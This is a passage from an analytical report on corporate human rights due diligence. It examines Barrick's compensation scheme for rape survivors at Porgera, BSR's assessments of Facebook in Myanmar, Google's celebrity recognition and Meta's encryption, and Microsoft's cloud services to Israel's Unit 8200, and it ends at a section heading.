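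### How much compensation is enough?

Enodo's finding that the payments were generous rests on a comparison with a 2010 case in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights awarded $60,000 to a woman raped by Mexican soldiers. The award was for suffering, not for lost earnings or other economic damage. Enodo scaled it down by the ratio of average incomes, using GDP per person of about $2,647 in Papua New Guinea and $16,201 in Mexico:

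$60,000 × 2,647 ÷ 16,201 ≈ $9,800

Enodo called this an adjustment for purchasing power. EarthRights objected that purchasing power depends on prices, not incomes. Prices were higher in Papua New Guinea than in Mexico, so EarthRights calculated that a woman in Porgera would need about $80,000 to buy what $60,000 buys in Mexico. The table compares the payments with both benchmarks, all converted at the December 2014 exchange rate.

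| | Kina | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the original package | 15,000 | 5,900 |
| Average original package | 23,600 | 9,200 |
| Mexican award, adjusted for income (Enodo) | 25,000 | 9,800 |
| Average package plus the later 30,000 kina | 53,600 | 21,000 |
| Reported settlement for each of the eleven women | 200,000 | 78,000 |
| Mexican award, adjusted for prices (EarthRights) | 204,000 | 80,000 |

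On these figures, the original package was slightly below even Enodo's benchmark. The money Barrick added after the protests raised the total above that benchmark, but only to about a quarter of EarthRights' figure.

EarthRights is right that Enodo mislabelled its method, but an adjustment for income might still be defensible, because the same sum changes a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Aftab (2016), in *Rights-Compatible Remedy*, replied that Enodo had relied on what it believed were undisputed principles of international law. EarthRights accepts that compensation for lost earnings may depend on income but denies that compensation for pain should. It points out that under Enodo's method a company would pay about 16 times as much for a rape in Canada as for one in Papua New Guinea.

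EarthRights has the better argument, because a woman's poverty does not make a rape less grave. Adjusting compensation for income also gives a company the least financial reason to prevent abuse where people are poorest. But $80,000 is not necessarily the correct figure, because it comes from one award against a government, made by a court with no authority over Papua New Guinea.

Barrick's own benchmark reflected what a woman might win in a local court, but the waiver also stopped her from suing in Canada, the United States or Australia, where Knuckey and Giannini expect awards would be much higher. A fair price for the waiver would have to take some account of those claims, even if they were uncertain.

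### What a remedy scheme has to decide

Any company that offers remedy, including to people harmed by its AI system, has to decide who qualifies, what proof they need, who sets the amount, what they sign away and who helps design the scheme. A scheme for one kind of abuse can use specialist staff, as Barrick's did, but it leaves victims of other abuses wondering why they are excluded. A low standard of proof suits crimes that leave few records, but it can also attract false claims, and people whom Barrick consulted feared that relatives would force women to make them if cash was on offer. Fixed payments are quick and spare women from arguing over how badly they were hurt, but they give the same amount for very different injuries. A few payment bands, set by someone independent of the company, might be a reasonable compromise.

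The first question should be who helps design the scheme, because the answer affects all the others. Knuckey and Giannini recommend that the company and survivors design it together or jointly appoint someone else to design it. Survivors could have told Barrick early on that being offered chickens would offend them, and which relatives might take their money. Barrick would have had to consult them carefully, because people who saw a woman taking part could have worked out that she had been raped.

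Aftab wrote at the end of Enodo's report that, given what he had learned, he was unsure whether he would have recommended creating the scheme. But for most of the women, the alternative was a justice system that offered very little. Barrick dismissed 14 people implicated in its investigation and gave evidence to the police, who made four arrests. By November 2015, the clinics knew of no convictions.

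## An assessment after the harm: Facebook in Myanmar

Survivors at Porgera received a flawed remedy from Barrick, but the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in western Myanmar, have so far won nothing from Facebook in court. In 2018, Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, paid the consultancy BSR to assess Facebook's effects on human rights in the country. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) gave Facebook a detailed plan for preventing further harm but did little to establish the company's part in the violence that had already happened.

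### The order of events

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, when few people there had ever been online. By January 2018 it had about 20 million users, roughly the number of internet users in the country. Most mobile phones came with the app preinstalled, and many people relied on it as their main source of information. Local organisations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook says human rights report shows it should do more in Myanmar* cites a Reuters investigation that found Facebook failed to act promptly on numerous warnings about posts that fuelled attacks on minorities.

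*US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, describes the army-led campaign against the Rohingya in 2017 as ethnic cleansing. BSR started its assessment in May 2018 and finished in September. In August, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that Myanmar's military and security forces had committed serious crimes under international law that called for criminal investigation and prosecution. According to *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the mission also found that Facebook had been an effective platform for spreading hate speech, had too few moderators and was slow to respond to threats against human rights defenders. Also in August, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. It published BSR's report in full on 5 November.

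The UN expects companies to make such assessments before they enter a market. Facebook's came about seven years after it entered Myanmar, too late for BSR's advice to prevent the worst harm.

### How BSR ranked the harms

BSR reviewed documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted around 60 other people during two visits to Myanmar, one made independently and the other as part of a series of meetings that Facebook managed. These people included activists, charities, technology start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors. BSR kept their names confidential for safety and gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell how many were at risk or whether any were Rohingya. Facebook commented on the report before BSR finalised it, but BSR kept editorial control.

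BSR started from the main human rights treaties and chose seven priorities: security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, standard of living and access to culture. It described the scale, scope and remediability of the harm under each in words rather than scores. It then considered how likely the harm was over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much leverage the company had.

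For culture and living standards, BSR listed only opportunities, such as digital payments and better-quality content, and no harms. Listing online shopping alongside incitement to violence makes it easy to forget that such benefits cannot offset harm.

BSR ranked security first because incitement put lives at risk. But it measured the scope of this harm among Facebook's 20 million users, and wrote that the risks affected only "a subset of Facebook users". It should have counted everyone the posts could endanger, since a mob can also kill people who have never had an account. BSR also described remedy as available, mainly through the prompt removal of content, while conceding that bodily harm might already have occurred. Deleting a post may prevent further attacks, but it does not help people who have already been injured. These mistakes did not affect the ranking, since security was already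 at the top, but they made it easier to overlook what Facebook might owe to past victims.

### Linked to the violence, or contributing to it?

BSR classed Facebook as directly linked to the security risks. In its view, users who broke Facebook's rules were responsible for the harm, and Facebook neither caused nor contributed to it. That classification carries no duty to provide remedy, and BSR said it was not recommending that Facebook provide any. It recommended that Facebook preserve evidence, cooperate with international investigators and help victims learn about remedies available elsewhere.

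The classification needed more argument than the few lines BSR gave it. BSR found that Facebook did contribute to violations of free expression when it removed legitimate posts by mistake. So it treated removing a post as Facebook's own conduct, but it never examined whether Facebook's ranking of posts had spread hatred to more people, or whether the company's dependence on advertising gave it a reason to let this happen. It came closest when it recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread in Myanmar.

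Two Rohingya women later made how Facebook ranked posts central to a lawsuit. *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states, describes their allegations. They allege that Facebook adjusted its algorithms to keep people on the site and show them more advertisements. They say angry posts drew more likes and comments, so the system showed them to more users, and the attention encouraged people to write more of them. The judges illustrate this with a user who posts a fish curry recipe and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more attention, so the user posts more stories and fewer recipes. The women do not allege that Facebook singled out anti-Rohingya posts for promotion.

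No court has tested these allegations at trial. If they are true, Facebook encouraged the conduct that did the damage, which fits the UN's definition of contributing. BSR's classification is also open to challenge on grounds unrelated to ranking, because under BSR's own later guidance, ignoring a known harm can amount to contributing to it. Facebook did take some action before 2018, but local groups had been warning it for years, and whether it had contributed in this way deserved a proper investigation.

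### Why BSR looked forward

The blog Opinio Juris criticised BSR for covering the atrocities only cursorily. It pointed out that the UN asks companies to "identify and assess" their impacts, while BSR had set out to "identify and prioritize" them. The difference in wording proves little by itself, but BSR did state that its priorities and recommendations were about the future. The blog was wrong to accuse BSR of ignoring direct linkage, a category BSR applied to most of the harms.

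The consultancy BSR defended its approach in a post, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, explaining that it had not wanted to repeat what was already known. The UN and others had documented the atrocities and Facebook's failings. But the UN mission was working from outside the company, and Facebook had not given it the figures it requested on hate speech in Myanmar. BSR could interview employees and read company documents, so it might have found out what Facebook's managers knew before the killings, who decided how many moderators to hire, and how widely the worst posts spread. The assessors at Marlin made findings about past killings and failures by the company, but BSR specified that its study was not an audit and did not cover how well Facebook's policies worked.

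The best-known conclusion of BSR's assessment may have come from Facebook. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, wrote that, according to BSR, "prior to this year, we weren't doing enough" to stop people using Facebook to incite violence. Meta's web page *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* still attributes this conclusion to BSR. But BSR's report contains no such finding. It comes closest when it notes that many of the people BSR consulted, and Facebook itself, thought the company's past efforts had fallen short. The admission was therefore largely Facebook's own, and it was more candid than anything BSR wrote about the company's responsibility. But Facebook did not explain which failures it meant or what it owed to anyone as a result.

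### The Rohingya lawsuit

A refugee who fled Myanmar after soldiers detained her father in 2012 sued Meta in California in 2021, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. She and a second woman who joined the suit sought at least $150 billion on behalf of Rohingya victims, arguing that Facebook was negligent and its product defective. A trial court dismissed the case because they had sued too late.

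On 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230 of a 1996 US law protects internet companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content, and under the court's earlier decisions, recommending posts counts as publishing. The women had also complained that people could post in Burmese but had to report dangerous posts through an English-language form. The court refused to consider this complaint separately because the women's lawyers had barely argued it.

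All three judges wrote that their court had come to read Section 230 too broadly. The women asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request. The case is not on the Ninth Circuit's list of such rehearings as of 1 November, *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026). Even a win on Section 230 might not be enough, because the trial court's ruling on the time limit still stands. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the appeals judges never decided whether that ruling was right.

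Section 230 deprives people harmed through a social media platform of much of the bargaining power that the threat of a lawsuit gave eleven women at Porgera. The law does not settle whether Facebook met its responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. But without a court order or a finding that it contributed to the harm, Facebook faces little outside pressure to pay.

### How much depended on others

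BSR argued that Facebook could not by itself fix its human rights impacts in Myanmar, and that the company's link to the violence "should not be overestimated". This is partly right, because soldiers and civilians carried out the attacks, and Facebook could not reform an army or repeal discriminatory laws. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with a non-standard system called Zawgyi, which made hate speech harder for software to detect. Moving the country to Unicode, the international standard, also required work by others besides Facebook.

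Facebook controlled its own moderation in Myanmar and improved it quickly by adding money and staff. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on there before users reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, that share had risen to 63%. Facebook had 60 Burmese-language reviewers in August 2018 and 99 by November. Myanmar's laws and politics had not improved in the meantime, and Facebook could have made the same investment years earlier. Other causes of the violence limit how much harm Facebook could have prevented, but they don't excuse its failure to use the means it had.

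Almost everyone BSR consulted wanted Facebook to have a team inside Myanmar, which would understand local tensions better. But the army could threaten employees based there. BSR recommended a small team in the country as a long-term aim, and advised Facebook to wait because it had just banned the army's leaders.

### Which recommendations outsiders can check

BSR made 29 recommendations in five groups. The table gives examples of what an outsider could and couldn't check in each.

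| Group | Number | Possible to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 4 | Whether Facebook publishes a human rights policy | Whether senior managers follow it |
| Enforcement of content rules | 8 | Whether it narrows its published definition of a terrorist organisation | Whether reviewers treat dangerous misinformation more strictly |
| Engagement, trust and transparency | 5 | Whether it publishes figures for Myanmar | Whether the figures are accurate |
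| Systemwide change | 7 | Whether it moves users to Unicode | What it tells officials in private about law reform |
| Future risks and opportunities | 5 | Whether it brings its scheme for businesswomen to Myanmar | Whether its plan for the 2020 election is adequate |

Most of the recommendations that are easiest to check are not the ones that lives depend on. Even published figures can mislead. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook took action against about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, of which it found 63%, or about 40,000, itself. That percentage would be the same whether it had missed another 10,000 posts or a million. To judge whether users were seeing less hate speech, outsiders would need an estimate of how much remained, ideally from a random sample of what people viewed. BSR recommended publishing prevalence figures for Myanmar.

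Cooperation with investigators is easier to confirm, because the investigators can say whether they have received anything. In an August 2020 update to Warofka's post, Facebook announced that it had begun giving data it had preserved in 2018 to the UN's investigative body for Myanmar. It also published a company-wide human rights policy in March 2021. But on its page about the assessment, Meta claims only in general terms that BSR's advice shaped its investments, and does not report what became of each recommendation.

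### Later assessments, and what a summary leaves out

Facebook had also commissioned assessments of Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka in 2018, and released their findings in May 2020. BSR assessed Cambodia, and another consultancy, Article One, assessed Indonesia and Sri Lanka (Facebook, 2020). BSR had praised the unredacted Myanmar report as an example for other companies to follow, but Facebook published only executive summaries of these three assessments, along with its responses (Allison-Hope and Lovatt, 2020, *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia*).

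The summaries were still useful. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook releases findings of independent human rights impact assessments* (2020) reports that the assessors' shared recommendations included being more open about how Facebook ranks posts in its News Feed, an issue BSR had hardly addressed in its Myanmar assessment. But a summary gives readers little chance to check the assessor's reasoning or the company's description of it. Only the full Myanmar report shows that BSR never made the finding Facebook attributed to it, and that BSR measured the danger to life by counting users. A company may have good reasons to withhold details that could identify interviewees or help people evade its rules. In Myanmar, however, BSR protected its interviewees by leaving out their names, and Facebook could still publish everything else.

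Meta later released only its own summary of an assessment of India, in July 2022. It also commissioned BSR to study encrypted messaging and Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine. In September 2022, BSR published its report on Israel and Palestine, which covered the fighting of May 2021 and found that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. BSR could therefore investigate a company's past conduct and still recommend improvements, which weakens its case for focusing mainly on the future in Myanmar.

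## Assessments made before launch: Google's face recognition and Meta's encrypted messaging

BSR assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar after the killings there, but it has also assessed products early enough to change them. One was a service that recognised celebrities in video, which Google released in October 2019. Another was Meta's plan to encrypt private messages on Messenger and Instagram, which BSR studied from 2019 to 2021. These assessments are the closest corporate precedents for reviewing an AI model before deployment. BSR clearly influenced the design of Google's service, but its influence on Meta is harder to see. Both companies had decided broadly what to do before BSR reported.

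### Google's celebrity recognition service

Film studios and broadcasters own huge libraries of video that are hard to search. Google's service compared the faces in a customer's footage with licensed images of celebrities, and labelled the scenes or frames in which each celebrity appeared. It covered thousands of celebrities from around the world, according to *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019).

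Most of the people at risk were not among the customers, which were media companies. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), the published summary of its assessment, focuses mainly on the celebrities themselves. Fame exposes them to far more harassment than most people face, especially if they are also targets because of their race, religion, sexuality or politics. Someone could use labelled images to make fake or inciting material about them. Children could end up in the database by accident. BSR also thought the risks were greater in news footage, amateur video and CCTV than in mainstream films.

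BSR identified four issues as the most significant: there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, meaningful consent is hard to obtain and record, celebrities can be vulnerable, and the risk varies with the type of footage. Most of these are design problems. BSR did not publish a ranking of the harms by severity, so readers can't tell, for example, whether it considered surveillance worse than harassment.

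Google had set the broadest limit before BSR reported. Bloomberg's *Google's Cloud Unit Won't Sell a Type of Facial Recognition Tech* reports that in December 2018 Google said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. The same year, Google decided to offer face recognition only for narrow, well-defined uses, starting with celebrity recognition. The table separates Google's own limits from those BSR recommended.

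| Limit on the released service | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| No general-purpose face recognition | Google's decision in 2018 |
| Google vets each customer, which must work in media, entertainment or sport | Google designed the service for media companies; BSR recommended the vetting |
| Customers may use it only on professionally filmed material that they own or have consent to use | BSR recommended contract terms limiting the content |
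| The list includes only people who chose a public career | BSR recommended a narrow definition of celebrity |
| Celebrities can ask Google to remove them | BSR recommended an opt-out |
| Customers cannot add faces to the list | Neither company credits this to BSR |

The last limit may be the most important, because a customer who could add faces could search for anyone, including a protester. Google also defined celebrity more narrowly than BSR, which would have allowed anyone who had "actively and deliberately sought a role in public life". That could include politicians. Google's definition centred on actors and athletes who made their living on screen. The narrower definition made the service less useful to a government that wanted to find and remove footage of its opponents.

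The opt-out only partly solved the problem of consent. Celebrities had to know the list existed before they could ask to be removed, and agreeing to appear in a film is different from agreeing to face recognition.

Google could not easily check that customers kept to its terms, because it saw little of how they used the service. BSR recommended regular discussions with customers about actual uses and possible misuse. BSR recorded how Google intended to act on the main recommendations about terms, definitions, opting out and vetting, but not on this one. A year later, Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) described the limits but gave no figures for customers rejected, celebrities removed or misuse discovered.

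Google Cloud shut down the image version of the service on 16 September 2025. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives the same date for the video version and recommends that users of the wider video service move to Gemini, Google's family of general AI models. The limits BSR helped write applied to one service with a fixed list of faces, so they do not automatically carry over to a general model. Google has also weakened a company-wide promise not to build technology for surveillance that violates international norms. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, it replaced that promise with a vaguer commitment to due diligence.

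### How BSR weighed privacy against child protection

In March 2019, Meta announced that it would make end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger and Instagram. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Meta cannot read the message, even under a court order. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, already worked this way. Messenger users had to turn encryption on for each conversation, and Instagram was only testing it.

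Encryption protects dissidents, journalists and people hiding from violent partners, but also people who abuse children. Meta was comparing images and videos in unencrypted messages with a database of known child sexual abuse material, and could not continue once it encrypted the messages.

The severity criteria did not help much with this choice. Meta had 2.8 billion users, so almost any harm would have a large scope, and BSR considered nearly all the risks highly likely to occur. The UN's rule against offsetting also prevented BSR from subtracting the harms from the benefits. BSR's *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption* (2022) called any attempt to judge encryption good or bad on balance "inherently flawed". GigaLaw's *Nonprofit Organization Endorses Meta's Plan to Expand Encryption* nevertheless summarised BSR's conclusion as "more good than harm".

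The UN's principles also do not explain what a company should do when protecting one right means limiting another. BSR therefore adapted the reasoning of human rights courts into a method it called counterbalancing, which applies these tests to any proposed restriction of a right:

- **Legitimacy:** the restriction must have an objectively legitimate purpose and address a precise threat.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the company may restrict the right only if it cannot achieve the same goal in another way, and must choose the least intrusive restriction that works.
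- **Non-discrimination:** the restriction must not discriminate between groups.
- **Reverting to principle:** the company should look for ways to preserve the core of the right, even if it cannot preserve the whole.

BSR applied the tests in both directions, first asking whether Meta could limit everyone's privacy to protect children. The purpose was clearly legitimate, but BSR thought that leaving messages unencrypted was unnecessary, because Meta could look for suspicious behaviour, such as an adult repeatedly contacting children he doesn't know, and could make abuse easier to report. BSR also found that reducing every user's privacy would be disproportionate. Homomorphic encryption might one day let Meta check an image without decrypting it, but Meta's research found that this would take about 20 million seconds, or over seven months, for each message.

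BSR then asked whether Meta could limit the protection of children to preserve privacy. This purpose was legitimate too, and BSR thought only end-to-end encryption could truly keep messages private. Meta could still preserve part of the children's right through the other safety measures. But BSR conceded that these measures could not fully stop people sharing known abuse images, and that victims suffer again each time someone shares an image of them.

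The assessors concluded that Meta should go ahead with encryption, invest in preventing abuse, and keep looking for a way to detect abuse images while leaving the encryption intact. They said Meta should not use such a method if it would probably lead to serious restrictions on free expression, for instance because governments would demand that Meta also scan for political material.

The tests required BSR to state each purpose and look for alternatives, but the answers depended heavily on how it framed the question. Meta has alternatives to reading messages if the goal is to stop adults from grooming children, but BSR found no full alternative if the goal is to stop known images from spreading. BSR's use of the non-discrimination test is also hard to accept. It called the test irrelevant to the loss of child protection because this loss would not fall disproportionately on any group, but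 the loss would fall on children and on adults whose childhood abuse appears in images that are still circulating. The method also handles only two rights at a time, as BSR acknowledged, and has no way to measure how much loss of privacy a given amount of abuse would justify.

BSR's conclusion may still be right, because leaving messages unencrypted also harms people. Wired's *Meta Just Happens to Expand Messenger's End-to-End Encryption* describes a Nebraska case in which police used a warrant to obtain a 17-year-old's Messenger chats from Meta. She and her mother faced criminal charges related to an alleged abortion. BSR warned that Meta might contribute to harm if it failed to encrypt, so holding back a product is not necessarily safer.

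### What Meta accepted, and what it later reversed

BSR made 45 recommendations. Meta (2022) committed to implementing 34 of them and partly implementing four, said it would assess whether six were feasible, and declined one.

These figures make BSR's influence look greater than it probably was. Meta counted a recommendation as "implementing" if the company was already taking steps consistent with it, and described BSR's proposals as broadly in line with an approach it had announced in December 2021. It also counted as "implementing" a recommendation to review the human rights effects of any scanning method it found before using that method, even though the one recommendation it declined was to keep looking for such methods. Meta argued that users expect nobody else to learn anything about a message's contents, so even scanning that left the encryption intact would break its promise to them.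 It therefore accepted the part of BSR's compromise that favoured privacy but rejected the research that might eventually have helped children more.

Meta also rejected BSR's recommendation that outside organisations audit the software it would use to detect harmful behaviour without reading messages. This refusal is easier to miss because Meta listed the recommendation as partly implemented. It agreed only to internal checks and called third-party audits neither appropriate nor effective. According to Meta, BSR had found that encryption would not in itself make the company a cause of harm or a contributor to it, provided that Meta took reasonable safety measures. Without outside audits, the public has little way to know whether those measures are good enough.

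Meta has since abandoned encryption on Instagram. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the feature was still off by default and unavailable in many places. Meta said that very few people used it and it would be removed from 8 May. *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (IANS, 2026) confirms that it was. Low use is a weak reason, since BSR had argued that privacy should not depend on users knowing enough to turn encryption on. However, Meta can now scan more Instagram messages for known abuse images. Removing encryption affects the same rights as adding it, so Meta should have weighed them just as carefully.

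### Timing, access and consultation

Google and Meta both brought in BSR before release but after choosing a direction. Google's *Respecting rights* says the company approached BSR before creating the celebrity tool, but *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) says the tool was already in development. Meta announced its encrypted messaging plan seven months before it commissioned BSR.

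BSR worked directly with Google's product team but did not review data on how well the service performed, which Google handled separately. BSR did warn that such tools might recognise people of some races more accurately than others. At Meta, BSR interviewed engineers and read internal documents, but relied on outside experts and Meta for technical judgements. An assessor of a frontier model would need more access, because a deployment review depends on test results.

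Consultation with affected people was weaker. BSR says its method for Google included consulting people who might be affected, but its summary does not identify them. For Meta, BSR argued that nobody could consult a representative sample of billions of users, and instead consulted academics and groups working on issues such as privacy, child protection and trafficking. But interviews can be useful without being representative, and BSR could have spoken to some teenagers or survivors whose images still circulate. It evidently thought such conversations were possible, because it recommended that Meta hold design workshops with children.

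### Could either assessment have stopped a launch?

Google asked BSR for an assessment to inform the development of its face recognition service, and Meta wanted one to ensure that it implemented encryption in line with human rights. Both companies largely assumed that the product would go ahead, but BSR still considered whether Meta should keep messages unencrypted, delay encryption until scanning became possible, or offer it only to adults. BSR thought that waiting would pose risks to privacy. An adults-only service would do little about images that adults send each other, and would deny encryption to teenagers who might need it for their physical safety.

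In its summary for Google, BSR did not discuss withholding the service altogether, but it did point out that competitors with weaker controls might serve customers Google turned away. This point resembles the argument about marginal risk in Anthropic's policy.

BSR could only advise, but Google's internal reviewers could decide against a project, and a council of senior executives could stop one in difficult cases. For example, Google said in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that it did not plan to release the code or models for a speech-generation system, because of the risk of harm. For an outside assessment to have a similar effect, a company would need to ask, before announcing a product, whether to launch it at all, and to state in advance what finding would make it stop.

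Public criticism can also stop a product, but only after release. In July 2026, Meta introduced a feature that let people make AI images from photos on public Instagram accounts. It included adults' public accounts by default and did not notify account holders when someone used their photos. Meta withdrew the feature within three days, after protests from privacy advocates, talent agencies and actors' unions, IANS reports.

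Assessments may have stopped other products without the public hearing about it. BSR, a consultancy, says in *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* that most of its assessments for technology companies are unpublished, and a company has little reason to publicise a product it decided not to release.

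## What a supplier can know about its customers: Microsoft and the Israeli military

Google could not easily check what customers did with its celebrity recognition service. Microsoft has the same problem on a far larger scale with Azure, its cloud storage and computing service. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Four months later, it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

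### From "no evidence" to a partial cut-off

The unit was Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for ten minutes and that the meeting was about cybersecurity.

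In early 2025, the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that Israel had relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 May that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. After dozens of employees were interviewed and documents were studied, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

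On 6 August, +972 Magazine, the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It described an archive of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Three intelligence sources said Unit 8200 had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, so *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a briefing by the advocacy group Ekō and three investor groups, overstates the evidence when it treats all 200 million hours as Palestinian calls.

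The army said it follows international law and that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it sold cloud services to the defence ministry.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including evidence of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but kept the rest of its business with the ministry. It closed the inquiry in June 2026 and reported the same findings in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company did not say outright in either announcement that the files were recordings of calls,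 and nobody working for it had opened them.

### Why the May review missed it

A cloud supplier can see some things about its customers and not others.

| Information | What Microsoft could see |
|---|---|
| Use of its software on the military's own servers | Nothing |
| Use of clouds run by other companies | Nothing |
| The contents of files on Azure | It does not look, in order to protect customers' privacy |
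| How much storage and which AI services the ministry bought | Its own business records |
| What the military told Microsoft's staff | Emails, messages, internal documents and staff's recollections |

In May, Microsoft warned that it could not see what happened on the military's own servers or in other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains the failure, because the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's servers. Smith later pointed to privacy, writing that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access. This also explains little, because Covington followed the same rule against opening customers' files and still found evidence in Microsoft's own records. The journalists had also drawn partly on internal Microsoft documents, as Ekō and the investor groups point out.

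The May review's question may have mattered more. Microsoft was looking for signs that its technology had helped to target or harm people, and it never published a definition of harm. An investigator looking for a link to an airstrike could easily overlook a large storage bill. But the review also cleared the ministry of breaking Microsoft's terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so its question was broad enough to cover the archive. The August investigation gave Covington a particular unit, type of data and server location to look into.

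The other likely reason is that the people who knew most were in Israel. Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, worked with the unit daily. One intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was but could easily guess, because the unit had told them it was out of server space and that the files were audio. Microsoft denies that it ever knew about the surveillance.

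Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported in August 2025 that Microsoft's leaders feared their staff in Israel had hidden key details from them. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and that Microsoft France took over running the unit. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, concludes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the May review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is press reports about what executives suspected. Microsoft does not mention the departures in its June summary.

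A review based on interviews depends on the candour of the people who built the service. Investigators would do better to start with usage records and emails, then ask staff to explain them.

Microsoft had good reason not to open the files, because few banks or governments would store records with a supplier that read them whenever a newspaper made an allegation. Giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms was a reasonable alternative. Microsoft could ask intelligence agencies for the same explanation before selling to them.

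### Linked to the surveillance, or contributing to it?

Israel's military recorded the calls, so Microsoft did not cause the surveillance. If Microsoft was only directly linked to the surveillance, it had to use its leverage but did not have to provide remedy. If it contributed, it also had to end its own part, whatever the military did next, and help provide remedy to Palestinians harmed by the surveillance.

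Amnesty International, Access Now and other rights groups took the second view. In a letter described in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), they asked Microsoft to suspend business that was "contributing to" grave abuses. The best evidence for this view is that Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people, while its own servers could hold only those of tens of thousands it classed as suspects. One source said that buying servers would have been much cheaper, so the unit could perhaps have built the archive without Microsoft, but a supplier can still enable a harm that its customer might have managed some other way. If +972 Magazine is right about the engineers, Microsoft built a tailored system for a spy agency and had strong reason to ask what it would store. Under BSR's guidance, failing to ask could itself amount to contributing to the harm.

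The case that Microsoft contributed to airstrikes is weaker. It depends on three anonymous sources, and the company has not published a finding on whether the archive helped to select targets. In its June summary, Microsoft mentions all three kinds of involvement when it describes its general procedures, but does not say which applied here or mention remedy.

The surveillance also had a serious purpose, which was to prevent attacks. Many of the Palestinians who carried out stabbings in 2015 were teenagers unknown to the security services, so watching known suspects would not have stopped them. Sariel wrote that attackers sometimes do not know a day beforehand that they will act. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives. But an officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the archive. Recording nearly everyone's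 calls would be hard to defend as the least intrusive way to prevent attacks, and using the recordings to justify arbitrary arrests does not serve that purpose.

Microsoft had little leverage left by September 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a rival, which sources named as Amazon. It also reports that Israel's defence IT units have moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, whose contracts aim to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. Microsoft ended its own involvement in the surveillance by cutting off the service, but this may have done little for the people being watched.

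Microsoft had more leverage in 2021, when the unit wanted a system that the company had not yet built. It could have insisted on written limits on the kinds of data the unit stored, but it had a strong reason not to ask, since by 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Israeli officials took the risk of losing a supplier seriously. In 2022, the Justice Ministry warned that French and German due diligence laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

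### Heightened due diligence in a conflict

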